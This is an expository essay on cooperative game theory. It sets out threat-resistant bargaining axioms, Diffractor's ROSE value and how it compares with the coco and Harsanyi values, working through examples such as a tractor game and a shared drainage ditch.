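One commenter on *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* suggested bargaining over which fallback to use, in the hope that each round would leave less to dispute. That doesn't help in Chicken, where choosing a fallback already means choosing how to divide the 4. Another commenter suggested that the fallback should be whatever really happens when negotiations fail, but acknowledged that nobody observes the conflicts that agreements prevent.

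### An axiom about destructive buttons

Diffractor then turned to axioms and made resistance to threats one of them. The *threat resistance* axiom compares any game with an enlarged version in which every player has extra actions that destroy payoffs.

In the enlarged game, each player *i* chooses an ordinary action and also an amount *d*<sub>*ij*</sub> to take away from each player *j*. This amount can be anything from 0 up to a fixed cap *D*<sub>*ij*</sub>. Players can also destroy their own payoffs. Pressing a button costs nothing, and it can accompany any ordinary action. If *u*<sub>*j*</sub> is what player *j* would have received without the buttons, player *j* now receives

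*u*<sub>*j*</sub> − (the sum of *d*<sub>*ij*</sub> over all players *i*)

A solution is threat-resistant if it gives everyone the same payoffs in the enlarged game as in the original, whatever the caps are. The caps must be finite but need not be equal. For example, Bob's button might destroy 1,000 of Alice's payoff while hers does nothing. If the buttons had to be equally powerful, a solution could pass the test merely because the threats cancelled out.

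The coco value violates the axiom. Kalai and Kalai describe a game in which the first player chooses between an outcome where both players get 2 and one where the first player gets 2 and the second gets 0. They call the second option a credible threat because the first player loses nothing by carrying it out, and the coco value gives the first player 3 and the second player 1. But the second outcome is the first with 2 of the second player's payoff destroyed, so a threat-resistant rule that ignores duplicate actions must treat the game as if both players received 2.

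Carpente and colleagues allowed the deletion of inferior actions in zero-sum games. Using that simpler axiom here would remove the ploughing along with the threat, and leave nothing to bargain over. Helping and harming are both inferior for Bob, because each gives him 0 and keeping the tractor gives him 4.

Weakening the coco value doesn't make it threat-resistant either. Suppose Bob still chooses the threat but receives only a fraction *s* of the gain from agreement instead of half. If his threatened action gives Alice *a* and Bob *b*, his payoff after bargaining is

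*b* + *s* × (10 − *a* − *b*)

Each unit of damage that Bob can do to Alice without lowering his own payoff increases the gain from agreement by 1, and Bob's payoff by his share, *s*. If *s* is one tenth, a button that does 100 units of damage raises his payoff by 10. The button gives him no advantage only if *s* is 0. His best choice is then to name the action he actually prefers, and he gets 4.

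This family of rules shows why threat resistance is hard to combine with continuity. The weakened rules are continuous, but they reward the button. The equilibrium fallback can avoid this, but it isn't continuous. Diffractor could find only two rules that were both continuous and threat-resistant, and one of them made Bob regret having extra actions.

### The five-axiom theorem

The theorem covers every two-player game with transferable utility in which Bob can act and Alice can only pay. The same argument applies with the names exchanged. It uses five axioms:

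- *Maximin payoff*: each player gets at least as much as they can guarantee themselves.
- *Threat resistance*: the destructive buttons change nothing.
- *Redundancy invariance*: adding a duplicate of an existing action changes nothing.
- *Pareto optimality*: the payoffs add up to the greatest possible total.
- *Action monotonicity for Bob*: Bob never ends up with less because he has an extra action.

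Only one rule satisfies all of them. Write *T* for the greatest total and *M* for the most that Bob can get from any of his actions without a payment. The rule gives

*M* to Bob and *T* − *M* to Alice.

In the tractor game, *T* is 10 and *M* is 4, so Alice gets 6 and Bob gets 4. She pays him just enough to make ploughing as good for him as keeping the tractor.

The proof starts with a different game in which this answer is unavoidable, and turns it into the tractor game one step at a time. In the starting game, Bob can either help, which gives Alice 10 and Bob 0, or press a settlement button, which gives Alice 6 and Bob 4. Bob can guarantee himself 4 by pressing the button. Alice is sure of at least 6 whatever he does, because she can refuse to pay him anything. These guarantees add up to 10, the greatest possible total, so by the maximin axiom Alice must get 6 and Bob 4.

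If Bob now gets destructive buttons that can take up to 26 from Alice and up to 4 from himself, threat resistance implies that the solution remains 6 and 4.

The next step is to restore the two missing actions. Keeping the tractor gives Alice 0 and Bob 4, which Bob could already achieve by pressing the settlement button and destroying 6 of Alice's payoff. Harm gives Alice −20 and Bob 0, which he could already achieve by pressing the settlement button and destroying 26 of her payoff and 4 of his own. Both actions are therefore duplicates, so by redundancy invariance, restoring them changes nothing.

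Finally, we take away the settlement button and all the destructive buttons. Bob can now only help, keep or harm, so this is the original tractor game. Because he has lost actions, action monotonicity implies that he can't get more than 4. He can still keep the tractor, so by the maximin axiom he can't get less than 4. He can also still help, so the greatest total is still 10, and by Pareto optimality Alice gets the other 6.

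The same steps work for any game of this kind. The settlement button gives Alice *T* − *M* and Bob *M*. The starting game also includes every action that gives Alice at least *T* − *M*. One of these actions always produces the greatest total, since Bob never gets more than *M*. All the other actions give Alice less than the settlement button does and give Bob no more, so Bob can reproduce them by destroying payoffs.

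The proof would have been almost immediate with a further axiom that nobody can receive more than the best payoff the game offers them without side payments. Bob could then get at most 4, and the maximin axiom already gives him at least that. Diffractor didn't assume this axiom because it is hard to justify. Someone who can do a lot for others but little for themselves might reasonably expect a large payment. The theorem instead derives the limit on Bob's payoff, which makes it more informative, but people who think Bob deserves a share of the gain will still dislike the result.

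### Comparing the three rules

The next table gives Bob's payoff under each rule as his options change.

| Bob's options | Coco value | Equilibrium fallback | Five-axiom rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help or keep | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| Help, keep or harm | 15 | 7 | 4 |
| The same, but harm pays Bob 4.01 | about 17 | about 17 | 4.01 |
| Help, keep, harm or plough a corner | 15 | 5.55 | 4.1 |
| Help, keep or harm, with a costless button that destroys up to 100 of Alice's payoff | 65 | 7 to 57 | 4 |

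The equilibrium fallback gives a range in the last row because Bob doesn't care whether he presses the button after talks fail. If he always breaks such ties in Alice's favour, he gets 7.

The coco value satisfies every axiom in the theorem except threat resistance. The equilibrium fallback, with ties resolved in Alice's favour, satisfies every axiom except action monotonicity for Bob. Without this tie-breaking rule, it can violate threat resistance too. Pareto optimality is also necessary. Without bargaining, Bob would keep the tractor, so Alice would get 0 and Bob would get 4. A rule that always assigned the no-bargaining payoffs, again with ties resolved in Alice's favour, would violate only Pareto optimality.

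The five-axiom rule gives no weight to costless threats, but it gives ordinary outside options more weight than the coco value does. Consider Kalai and Kalai's manufacturer, who can sell either to a distributor or to another buyer, and suppose the distributor's only possible action is to pay. If the other buyer's price is above the cost of production but below what the item is worth to the distributor, each extra dollar that buyer offers raises the manufacturer's payoff by a full dollar under the five-axiom rule, compared with 50 cents under the coco value.

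### Why monotonicity for Bob doesn't bring back the threat

Kalai and Kalai proved that action monotonicity and four other axioms give Bob 15. Diffractor's theorem also uses action monotonicity but gives him 4. The two proofs are consistent because Kalai and Kalai apply the axiom to both players in all two-player games, while Diffractor applies it only to Bob in games where Alice has no choice of action.

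Their proof uses an intermediate game in which Bob's only action is to wreck the crop, while Alice has a rescue button that would give her −5 and Bob 15. In that game, Alice acts and Bob can only pay. With the names exchanged, Diffractor's theorem gives Alice the most she can obtain for herself, −5, and Bob the remaining 15. The coco value gives the same answer, so both rules prescribe 15 for Bob if he really has no alternative to harming Alice.

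They differ on what happens when he has one. We get back to the tractor game by letting Bob help or keep his tractor again and taking away Alice's rescue button. If action monotonicity applied to both players, neither change could reduce Bob's payoff below 15, but Diffractor's axioms give him 4. So either Bob loses by regaining options or Alice gains by losing one. No threat-resistant rule that satisfies the other axioms can avoid this, however we extend it to games in which both players act.

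Kalai and Kalai's example of two neighbours who share a lawn shows what this could mean in practice. When both sprinklers work, the neighbours are in identical positions and can produce a total of 6, so any rule that treats them alike and wastes nothing gives each 3. If one sprinkler breaks, only the other neighbour can act, and the most that neighbour can get without a payment is 1, from watering the lawn. The five axioms therefore give 1 to the neighbour who waters and 5 to the other. A neighbour who can break their own sprinkler unnoticed would get 5 instead of 3 by doing so.

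Kalai and Kalai's objection therefore applies to every symmetric and efficient extension of Diffractor's theorem. Its strength depends partly on how easily people can give up their own options. Giving up an option is often easier than building a weapon, but a rule that rewards building the weapon can make the other side's losses much larger. The axioms do not represent how difficult either action is.

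### How much the axioms assume about agents

The maximin axiom has the clearest connection with behaviour, because it requires only that Bob can refuse an agreement and wants a higher payoff.

Pareto optimality is also close to a claim about behaviour, provided that the players know all the payoffs and can make binding agreements. If they were about to leave money unclaimed, either of them could propose a better deal. But rationality alone doesn't guarantee that they would find one. Kalai and Kalai discuss a theorem of Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite, which shows that when each side knows something the other doesn't, no negotiation procedure can, in general, guarantee a sale whenever the item is worth more to the buyer than it costs the seller to make. If only Bob knew what his tractor could earn elsewhere and only Alice knew what ploughing was worth to her, they might both bargain rationally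 and still fail to agree.

Redundancy invariance is mainly about how we describe a game. If two of Bob's actions have identical consequences for everyone, having both gives him no more real choice than having one, so listing both should make no difference. Diffractor's proof needs only this weak version of the axiom, while Kalai and Kalai's version also covers actions that duplicate random mixtures of other actions.

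Action monotonicity for Bob is harder to justify from behaviour. Kalai and Kalai acknowledge that it is "well-known to be violated" when players act without binding agreements. They argue that an arbitrator should want it. That is a reason to choose a rule that satisfies it, but it doesn't show that rational people would arrive at such a rule by themselves.

An extra option can hurt Bob because his options also affect how much Alice needs an agreement. Discovering that he can plough a corner of Alice's field lowers his payoff from 10 to 7 if he makes the final demand, but raises it from 4 to 4.1 if she makes the final offer. Requiring that an extra option never hurt Bob therefore rules out a way of negotiating in which both people may be perfectly rational.

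Bob could adopt a policy of never using the extra option, as the commenter suggested for the drivers in Chicken. But after talks fail, he would rather plough the corner for 4.1 than keep the tractor for 4, so he would have to be able to bind himself against his later interests. He would need the same power to make his threat to wreck the crop believable. Anyone who defends action monotonicity by granting him this power needs another reason to deny it to him when he makes threats.

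One model of behaviour satisfies all five axioms. In it, Alice makes a single final offer and Bob can't bind himself to anything, so he gets *M* and she gets the rest. The model explains the formula, but it gives all the power to set terms to Alice, who has no actions of her own. None of the axioms is about offers, so they can't explain why she should have that power.

Threat resistance is the axiom most directly about outcomes, since it requires that the buttons leave the payoffs unchanged. But Diffractor's reason for accepting it is about agents. If Alice pays more because Bob has brought a gun he doesn't want to use, she gives him a reason to bring one. This supports a policy of ignoring guns, provided Bob can foresee that policy. The theorem doesn't show that rational agents would follow it, because one of the theorem's premises is that the gun doesn't affect what they agree to.

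## The ROSE value for two or more active players

The five-axiom rule gives Bob the most he can get from any of his actions without a payment. Once Alice can act too, that amount depends on what she does, so the rule no longer gives an answer. Diffractor got around this by letting one player commit to a strategy before the other responds, then averaging over who commits first.

### Extractable surplus

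Suppose Alice and Bob share a drainage ditch, which each can maintain or neglect. The table gives Alice's payoff first, then Bob's.

| | Bob maintains | Bob neglects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice maintains | 4, 4 | 0, 6 |
| Alice neglects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each gains by neglecting the ditch, whatever the other does, so without an agreement they get 1 each. Their total is highest, at 8, if both maintain it. They still have to settle whether one should pay the other.

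Suppose Alice can commit herself first. Bob will go along with her plans only if he gets at least as much as his best selfish reply would give him, so she can offer him that amount and keep the rest. Her *extractable surplus* is the greatest total that is still possible after her move, minus the most Bob could get for himself after it. If her strategy is *x* and his reply is *y*, this is

*S*<sub>Alice</sub>(*x*) = max<sub>*y*</sub> [*u*<sub>Alice</sub>(*x*, *y*) + *u*<sub>Bob</sub>(*x*, *y*)] − max<sub>*y*</sub> *u*<sub>Bob</sub>(*x*, *y*)

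If she commits to maintaining the ditch, the greatest total is 8, but Bob could neglect it and get 6, so she can extract only 2. If she commits to neglecting it, Bob's best selfish reply is to neglect it too and get 1. The total would be 5 if he maintained it alone, so she can leave him with 1 and keep 4. Randomising between the two actions gives her an amount between 2 and 4. Bob can extract 8 − 5 = 3 by committing to maintain the ditch, or 6 − 1 = 5 by committing to neglect it.

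Both of these deals waste something, because one person still neglects the ditch. In what Diffractor calls an *initiative game*, the follower therefore makes a proposal too, under which both people maintain the ditch, the leader gets as much as the leader could have extracted, and the follower keeps the rest.

| Who commits first | Alice's payoff | Bob's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 4 | 4 |
| Bob | 3 | 5 |
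| Average | 3.5 | 4.5 |

The average is the ROSE value. Both of them maintain the ditch, and Alice pays Bob 0.5. If *T* is the greatest total, and *S*<sub>Alice</sub> and *S*<sub>Bob</sub> now stand for the most that each can extract with their best strategy, the general formula for two players is

½*T* + ½(*S*<sub>Alice</sub> − *S*<sub>Bob</sub>) for Alice and ½*T* + ½(*S*<sub>Bob</sub> − *S*<sub>Alice</sub>) for Bob.

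The coco value has the same form, but its second term comes from a contest in which each player tries to get a higher payoff than the other. Neither can do so here, because each can match the other's payoff by neglecting the ditch, so the coco value gives them 4 each. ROSE favours Bob slightly because cooperation is worth more to him. Either can neglect the ditch and buy the other's labour for 1, but that labour is worth 6 to Bob and only 5 to Alice.

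In the tractor game, the formula gives the same answer as the five-axiom rule. If Alice leads, she extracts 10 − 4 = 6. If Bob leads, Alice has no replies to choose from, so he can extract only his own payoff, which is at most 4. Alice gets 6 and Bob gets 4 in either order.

### Why a destructive button cancels out

If Alice gains a costless button that destroys up to 10 of Bob's payoff, she can guarantee that she finishes at least 10 ahead of him by neglecting the ditch and pressing the button. Bob can limit her lead to 10 by neglecting the ditch too. The coco value therefore rises to 9 for Alice and falls to −1 for Bob.

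Suppose Alice commits to neglecting the ditch and pressing the button, which destroys an amount *d* of Bob's payoff. The greatest total falls from 5 to 5 − *d*, and Bob's best selfish payoff falls from 1 to 1 − *d*, so under ROSE her extractable surplus is still (5 − *d*) − (1 − *d*) = 4. If Bob leads, the button doesn't help Alice either, because pressing it adds nothing to her own payoff or to the total. He can still extract 5, so the ROSE value stays at 3.5 and 4.5. The two reductions cancel because the button lowers Bob's payoff from every reply equally, which would not be true of a threat that spared only the replies Alice wanted.

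The two values also differ over threats that hurt the person making them. In an example from Kohlberg and Neyman, the first player can either cooperate or leave both players with nothing. If the first player cooperates, the second chooses whether their payoffs are 1 and 5 or 2 and 4. The coco value gives each player 3, and Kohlberg and Neyman hold that a cooperative process can't ignore the threat of ruin. Under ROSE, the first player can extract 6 − 5 = 1 and the second can extract 6 − 1 = 5, so they get 1 and 5. If ruin left the first player with −1 instead of 0, the coco value would change to 2.5 and 3.5, but the ROSE value wouldn't change.

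But a rule that resists threats doesn't necessarily favour the weaker party. In an example from Kalai and Kalai, two hot-dog sellers each choose between a beach and an airport, and can earn $240 together. If the second seller commits to the beach, the first could earn $50 by competing there or $40 at the airport, so the second pays the first $10 to go to the airport and keeps $190. If the first seller commits to the beach, it has to pay the second $20 to go to the airport and keeps $80. The ROSE value gives the first seller $65 and the second $175. The coco value, which rewards threats, gives them $95 and $145, so the weaker first seller would prefer it.

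### Who may commit, and to what

Diffractor arrived at initiative games by thinking about Chicken. Two drivers who both refuse to give in to threats will crash, but if only one can commit first, the other does best to swerve.

Specifying what the leader may commit to is harder. If Alice chooses an action by predicting Bob's response, Bob can adopt a response policy that influences her choice. Alice can then adopt a policy for responding to his policies, and so on. Diffractor thought that at all higher levels both players converge on doing as much harm as they can unless the other gives in. An initiative game therefore stops at the first level, where the leader commits to a strategy and the follower maximises their own payoff.

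This restriction removes one of Bob's most useful threats by assumption. The umpire in Nash's 1953 model would enforce a contract in which Bob promises to wreck Alice's crop unless she pays him. In an initiative game he can commit to wrecking the crop, but not to wrecking it *unless* she pays. Diffractor stops at the first level because it seems to be the only one at which nobody is trying to extort anything. That is a good reason to choose this model if you already want a threat-free rule, but it can't show that rational agents would stop there.

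The follower knows the probabilities in the leader's strategy but doesn't see the resulting action. Without this restriction, the average could give someone less than their maximin payoff. In an example that Diffractor credits to Alex Mennen, Alice says heads, tails or pass, and Bob says heads or tails. Alice wins 1 from Bob if they match, loses 1 if they don't, and wins 0.5 if she passes. If the follower heard the leader's choice first, Alice would get 0.5 by leading and 1 by following, so Bob would lose 0.75 on average. But he can limit his expected loss to 0.5 by tossing a coin. When Alice knows only that he will toss a coin, she gets 0.5 in either order.

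Initiative isn't always an advantage. Suppose Alice and Bob each choose one of two rooms. If they choose the same room, Alice gets 0 and Bob gets 10. If they choose different rooms, Alice gets 10 and Bob loses 10. When Alice leads, she has to choose at random to stop Bob from matching her choice, but this also makes it harder for them to choose the same room, which gives the greatest total payoff, so she can extract only 5. When Bob leads, he can extract nothing, because Alice's best selfish payoff is always as large as the greatest total still available. Alice therefore gets 5 by leading and 10 by following, while Bob gets 0 by leading and 5 by following. ROSE gives Alice 7.5 and Bob 2.5.

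### The bomb in the group house

The usual way to extend a two-player rule to larger groups is the *Shapley value*. Players join a group one at a time in random order, and each receives whatever their arrival adds to the group's worth. We can use a two-player rule to calculate any group's worth by treating its members as one player and everyone else as the other. Kohlberg and Neyman show that Harsanyi's extension of the coco value also has a random-order form, in which a player's value is the average, over all orders, of the threat power of the group made up of that player and everyone before them.

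Diffractor first tried to extend ROSE with the Shapley value, but found that a player could receive less than they could guarantee themselves. In the example, several people share a house with a bomb that will explode unless someone puts a dollar into it. We can treat the bomb as a player that gets 0 by exploding and −1 by not exploding. Suppose two residents, Carol and Dave, each value the house at 100. The greatest total payoff is then 199, and the bomb's maximin payoff is 0.

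In the order Carol, bomb, Dave, Carol first leads alone against a team of the bomb and Dave. The greatest total is 199, and the team's best selfish outcome is 99, because Dave would lose far more from an explosion than the bomb would gain. Carol can therefore extract 199 − 99 = 100. After the bomb joins her, they lead against Dave alone and can extract 199 − 100 = 99. The bomb has reduced the group's worth by 1, so it receives −1.

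If the bomb comes first or last, it receives 0. Its average over all orders is therefore −⅓. With nine residents, the average would be −0.8. The bomb would rather explode than accept either average.

The problem comes from treating the bomb and Dave as one player. A team that cares only about its combined payoff keeps the bomb from exploding without outside payment, so Carol has no reason to contribute. Whichever group includes the bomb pays to keep it from exploding, and is worse off for including it.

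ROSE instead gives every player their own place in the order. With the order Carol, bomb, Dave, the bomb can still choose to explode and get 0, so Carol has to leave it at least 0. Carol and the bomb can get 99 between them after leaving Dave his 100, so Carol gets 99 and the bomb gets 0. Over all six orders, the bomb gets 0 and the residents average 99.5 each, so they share the one-dollar cost.

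### The general definition

To define the value for any number of players, number them from 1 to *n* in order of initiative. Let *V*(*a*:*b*) be what players *a* to *b* can secure together when everyone before player *b* has committed to a strategy and player *b* is about to choose. For the last player,

*V*(*a*:*n*) = the largest expected total payoff of players *a* to *n* that player *n* can bring about.

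For every earlier player,

*V*(*a*:*b*) = the maximum, over player *b*'s strategies, of *V*(*a*:*b*+1) − *V*(*b*+1:*b*+1).

In words, the group takes on the next player and gives that player what they could have secured by acting for themselves. Player *b* chooses the strategy that leaves the group with the most after this transfer. We have to work backwards from the last player, because what the group must give each player depends on the players who come later.

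Player *b*'s payoff in the initiative game is then

max *V*(1:*b*) − max *V*(1:*b*−1)

where each maximum is over the strategies of the players who have already committed. The second term is zero for player 1. Each player receives what they add to the group formed by everyone before them, and the payoffs add up to the greatest total because all the intermediate terms cancel. The ROSE value is the average of these payoffs over all *n*! orders, which is why Diffractor called it Random-Order Surplus Extraction.

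With two players, *V*(1:1) is the extractable surplus from the ditch example. Diffractor found the right equations for larger games partly by testing whether adding a player who has only one action and always gets zero left the other players' results unchanged, as it should. A first attempt at the four-player equations failed this test. In the final definition, players randomise independently, because Diffractor could not prove one of the desired properties when they could coordinate their randomising.

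The definition gives a sensible answer to the game in which three players all want the same outcome. Under Harsanyi's value, the third player must give each of the others 2/9 in return for not spoiling it. Under ROSE, no player can receive more than 2, their best possible payoff in the game, and the three payoffs must add up to 6, so each player gets 2.

The ROSE value is hard to compute in large games. Ten players can take the initiative in more than 3.6 million orders, and each order requires its own nested calculation. Averaging a random sample of orders would give a good approximation if each initiative game could be solved efficiently, but Diffractor left open whether that is possible.

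### The ten desiderata

Before defining the ROSE value, Diffractor listed ten desirable properties for a solution. No solution can have all ten, because the coco value is the only solution with a certain subset of them, and it isn't threat-resistant. The table shows which properties Diffractor established for ROSE in games with transferable utility.

| Desideratum | Meaning | Status for ROSE |
|---|---|---|
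| Two-player reduction | A group's worth comes from a two-player game between the group and everyone else | Fails with three or more players |
| Shift invariance | A fixed addition to a player's payoff adds the same amount to what that player receives | Proved |
| Pareto optimality | The payoffs add up to the greatest total | Proved |
| Continuity | Tiny changes in payoffs never cause large changes in the solution | Proved |
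| Redundancy invariance | Actions that duplicate mixtures of existing actions change nothing | Proved |
| Threat resistance | Costless destructive buttons change nothing | Proved |
| Payoff dominance | A player who is ahead of another in every outcome receives more | Unproved |
| Maximin payoff | Each player gets at least as much as they can guarantee themselves | Proved |
| Sub-max | No player gets more than the best payoff the game offers them | Proved |
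| Action monotonicity | An extra action never hurts the player who gains it | Fails, except for whoever commits first |

Diffractor also proved that ROSE treats identical players alike, gives nothing to a player who has no payoffs and no influence, and doesn't change when payments become explicit actions in the game. If people play two unrelated games at once, the ROSE value is the sum of its values for the two games.

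By the continuity result, changing every payoff in a two-player game by at most some small amount changes the ROSE value by at most four times that amount. Diffractor valued continuity partly because if Bob's preferences shift very slightly, Alice should be able to restore his old incentives with small payments and bargain from there. One commenter would have given up continuity for stronger resistance to threats.

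Diffractor didn't try to prove payoff dominance but was confident that it holds for two players. It does, at least in the sense that the player who is ahead never receives less. Suppose Alice is ahead of Bob in every outcome. Bob leads with his best strategy, and Alice gives the reply that produces the greatest total. Bob has to leave Alice at least as much as that reply gives her, so he can extract no more than his own payoff there. Now suppose Alice leads with the action she used in that reply. She can let Bob respond selfishly and keep her own payoff. Bob then gets at least as much as he did before, and Alice gets at least as much as Bob, so she can extract at least as much as he could.

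With three players, payoff dominance can fail. Suppose Bob can keep a pond that he and Alice enjoy, or drain it for Carol, who wants the land. If he keeps it, Alice gets 6, Bob 5 and Carol 0. If he drains it, Alice gets 1, Bob 0 and Carol 20. Alice is 1 ahead of Bob either way, but the ROSE value gives her 3.5, Bob 5 and Carol 12.5. Carol always has to compensate Bob for losing the pond, because only he can drain it, but she has to compensate Alice in only half of the six orders. This isn't a strong objection to ROSE. Kohlberg and Neyman consider payoff dominance unreasonable for more than two players, and it seems fair that the person who decides should have a stronger claim than a bystander.

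Sub-max is more troubling. A commenter on Diffractor's proposal described a baker who has already made a loaf and can only sell it to Alice or throw it away. ROSE gives the baker about a cent, however hungry Alice is. The commenter suggested bargaining before the loaf is baked. If the ingredients cost $1, Alice could promise to pay $1.01 for the loaf, or $2.02 if she pays only when she wants it and there is a 50% chance that she will. This covers the baker's costs but leaves almost no profit.

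The same property gives an attractive answer for Kohlberg and Neyman's corrupt official. When many equally profitable projects compete for a single licence, Harsanyi's value gives the official nearly all the profit from the approved project. ROSE gives the official nothing, because the official's payoff is zero whichever project is approved. Most people would want to pay the baker but not the official, yet both control something worthless to them and valuable to someone else.

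### Players without money

So far we have assumed that the players can pay each other in money they value equally. Diffractor extended ROSE to games without money by using an imaginary currency. We pick a Pareto-optimal outcome and find weights for the players' utilities that give this outcome the greatest weighted total. The weights serve as exchange rates, so we can convert everyone's payoffs into the currency, calculate the ROSE value and convert it back. If this returns the outcome we started with, that outcome is a *ROSE equilibrium*, and it requires no payments between players.

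Suppose Alice and Bob can't pay each other for work on the ditch. If one unit of Alice's utility is worth 1.5 units of Bob's, the outcome in which both maintain the ditch is worth 6 to Alice and 4 to Bob in the imaginary currency. Alice can extract 7.5 − 1 = 6.5 by neglecting the ditch, and Bob can extract 6 − 1.5 = 4.5. The ROSE value is therefore 5 + 1 = 6 for Alice and 4 for Bob. They already get these amounts when both maintain the ditch, so that outcome is a ROSE equilibrium.

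This equilibrium is not the only one. If one unit of Alice's utility is worth half a unit of Bob's, the same calculation selects payoffs of 2 and 5. If it is worth 4 units of Bob's, the payoffs are 4.625 and 1.5. Alice and Bob can reach either outcome by randomising, so they still have three equilibria to argue over. Diffractor suggested bargaining again over which equilibrium to choose, with each round raising what both players can count on if the next one fails. The disagreements might then shrink quickly, but Diffractor hadn't proved this. Harsanyi had proposed the same remedy for his own solution, which can also have several equilibria.

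Diffractor proved that such equilibria exist for any continuous, Pareto-optimal rule that meets some modest further conditions. For example, adding a duplicate action or an option to harm only oneself must not change the result. The proof was difficult because it requires finding a point that the calculation leaves unchanged, and the usual fixed-point theorems require convex sets, which this problem lacks. Diffractor had to use a more general notion of convexity from a 1991 paper by Horvath.

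ROSE fails one of the theorem's conditions. Converting a payoff back from the currency means dividing by the player's weight, which is undefined if the weight is zero. The theorem therefore gives every player the power to do others tiny favours, and requires that a player with zero weight still receive a positive amount for them. The converted payoff then grows without limit as the weight approaches zero, so no equilibrium can have a weight of zero. Under ROSE, the recipients give the player only enough currency to make the favour worthwhile. That amount shrinks with the weight, so the converted payoff need not grow.

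Games without money may still always have ROSE equilibria. Diffractor hoped to repair the proof, since most of it should still apply, but listed the repair as an open problem. The difficulty doesn't affect games with transferable utility, where the definition always gives exactly one answer.

### Where the uniqueness argument stops

The last step of the one-sided proof takes away Bob's settlement button and uses the action monotonicity axiom to show that he can't gain from losing it. This step fails when both players can act, because ROSE itself then violates action monotonicity.

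In Kalai and Kalai's example, two neighbours, Alice and Bob, share a lawn. If both have working sprinklers, the leader can refuse to water and pay the follower 1 to do it, so the leader gets 5 and the follower gets 1. If Bob's sprinkler breaks, he gets 5 even when Alice leads.

Diffractor proved that an extra action never hurts the player who commits first. This weaker form of monotonicity is a statement about initiative games, so a proof that assumed it in place of the missing axiom would persuade only people who already agreed to judge a bargain by who could commit first.

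The other properties don't single out ROSE either. Diffractor proved most of them for each order of initiative separately, so a rule under which Alice always leads would also be threat-resistant, continuous and Pareto-optimal, and would give everyone at least their maximin payoff. In the ditch game, that rule would give her 4. Any fixed weighting of the two orders has the same properties, so the axioms allow her any payoff from 3 to 4. Requiring equal treatment of identical players would leave only the equal weighting, but it would not explain why the solution should be an average of initiative games.

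Kohlberg and Neyman's theorem suggests another approach. ROSE satisfies four of their five axioms: efficiency, symmetry, additivity and the null player axiom. Adding the fifth axiom, balanced threats, gives Harsanyi's value, so ROSE must violate balanced threats. When Alice and Bob play the tractor game alongside the second game that cancels every threat power, ROSE gives Alice 11 and Bob −11, but balanced threats requires both to get zero. When Kohlberg and Neyman replace balanced threats with an axiom about what each group can guarantee itself, they get the older method based on maximin payoffs. The first four axioms are the same in both cases, and the fifth determines how to measure a player's strength.

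For two players, it is easy to write a fifth axiom that gives ROSE. It would require that both players get zero whenever the greatest total is zero and they can extract equal amounts. In the ditch game, we can add a second game in which Alice loses 3.5 and Bob loses 4.5 whatever they do. The greatest total falls to 0 and each player can now extract 0.5, so the axiom gives both of them zero. By additivity, the ditch game must be worth 3.5 to Alice and 4.5 to Bob. The same method works for every two-player game.

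This is a valid uniqueness theorem, but it is unlikely to persuade anyone because the new axiom already contains ROSE's way of measuring strength. Balanced threats contains Harsanyi's in much the same way, though Kohlberg and Neyman's story about the official gives that axiom some independent appeal. ROSE needs an axiom that people would find at least as natural as balanced threats before they knew it implied ROSE.

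Diffractor later added a note to the proposal reporting a uniqueness proof for two active players. The proof has the same structure as the one-sided proof, but its axioms were "nonobvious enough" that Diffractor wasn't entirely satisfied. As far as is known as of December 2026, nobody has published a characterisation of ROSE from obvious axioms or repaired the existence proof. A commenter suggested one variant in which players can take the initiative repeatedly and another in which every payment loses a fraction of its value, but did not work out either.

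Recent axiomatic work has concentrated on values that reward threats. *Learning Strategic Value and Cooperation in Multi-Player Stochastic Games through Side Payments* shows that one way of extending such a value to games that unfold over time can create new bargaining power. A player who can steer the others towards better or worse situations may gain an advantage at one stage, even if no group short of all the players has any threat power over the entire game. It is unknown whether initiative would have a similar effect in a version of ROSE for such games.

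In the comments on the proposal, Diffractor also reported a different candidate that provably handles the conditional threats that ROSE is vulnerable to, but said it still needed a lot of work. Diffractor's later posts were about robust optimisation and updateless decision theory, and the candidate remains unpublished.

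## Bargaining rules that depend little on how bad disagreement is

Diffractor lacked a satisfying uniqueness theorem for games in which both sides can act, but economists have many such theorems for a simpler kind of problem. In a *fixed bargaining problem*, two people choose from a set of possible agreements, get fixed disagreement payoffs if they can't agree, and can't pay each other. The only way to threaten someone is to make disagreement worse for them. This improves the threatener's outcome under Nash's solution, but helps less or not at all under some other rules.

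### Counting down from the best attainable payoff

Suppose Alice and Bob want to spend an evening together.

| Evening | Alice's payoff | Bob's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Play | 1 | 0 |
| Film | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Concert | 0 | 1 |
| No agreement | 0 | 0 |

They can also toss a weighted coin to choose between two evenings. The Pareto-optimal agreements therefore form two straight edges on a graph of their payoffs, which meet at the point for the film.

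As before, weights *w* convert both people's payoffs into an imaginary currency. If Alice has the initiative, she can commit to one proposal, which Bob can accept or refuse. Her best proposal is her favourite agreement among those that give Bob at least his disagreement payoff. Her payoff from that agreement is her *best attainable payoff*, *b*<sub>Alice</sub>. Her extractable surplus is *w*<sub>Alice</sub>*b*<sub>Alice</sub>, and Bob's, defined the same way, is *w*<sub>Bob</sub>*b*<sub>Bob</sub>.

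At a ROSE equilibrium, or *ROSE point*, the agreed payoffs *u* have the greatest weighted total and also equal the ROSE value. For Alice, this means

*w*<sub>Alice</sub>*u*<sub>Alice</sub> = ½(*w*<sub>Alice</sub>*u*<sub>Alice</sub> + *w*<sub>Bob</sub>*u*<sub>Bob</sub>) + ½(*w*<sub>Alice</sub>*b*<sub>Alice</sub> − *w*<sub>Bob</sub>*b*<sub>Bob</sub>)

which rearranges to

*w*<sub>Alice</sub>(*b*<sub>Alice</sub> − *u*<sub>Alice</sub>) = *w*<sub>Bob</sub>(*b*<sub>Bob</sub> − *u*<sub>Bob</sub>).

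Both people fall short of their best attainable payoffs by the same weighted amount. The weights come from the slope of the frontier. If raising Alice's payoff by one unit lowers Bob's by *k* units, her weight is *k* times his. At a corner, *k* can take any value between the slopes of the two edges that meet there.

Nash's solution meets a very similar condition, which de Clippel (2004), in *An Axiomatization of the Nash Bargaining Solution*, credits to Harsanyi:

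*w*<sub>Alice</sub>(*u*<sub>Alice</sub> − *d*<sub>Alice</sub>) = *w*<sub>Bob</sub>(*u*<sub>Bob</sub> − *d*<sub>Bob</sub>).

Nash and ROSE both take their weights from the slope of the Pareto frontier, but Nash equalises weighted gains over the disagreement payoffs, while ROSE equalises weighted shortfalls from the best attainable payoffs.

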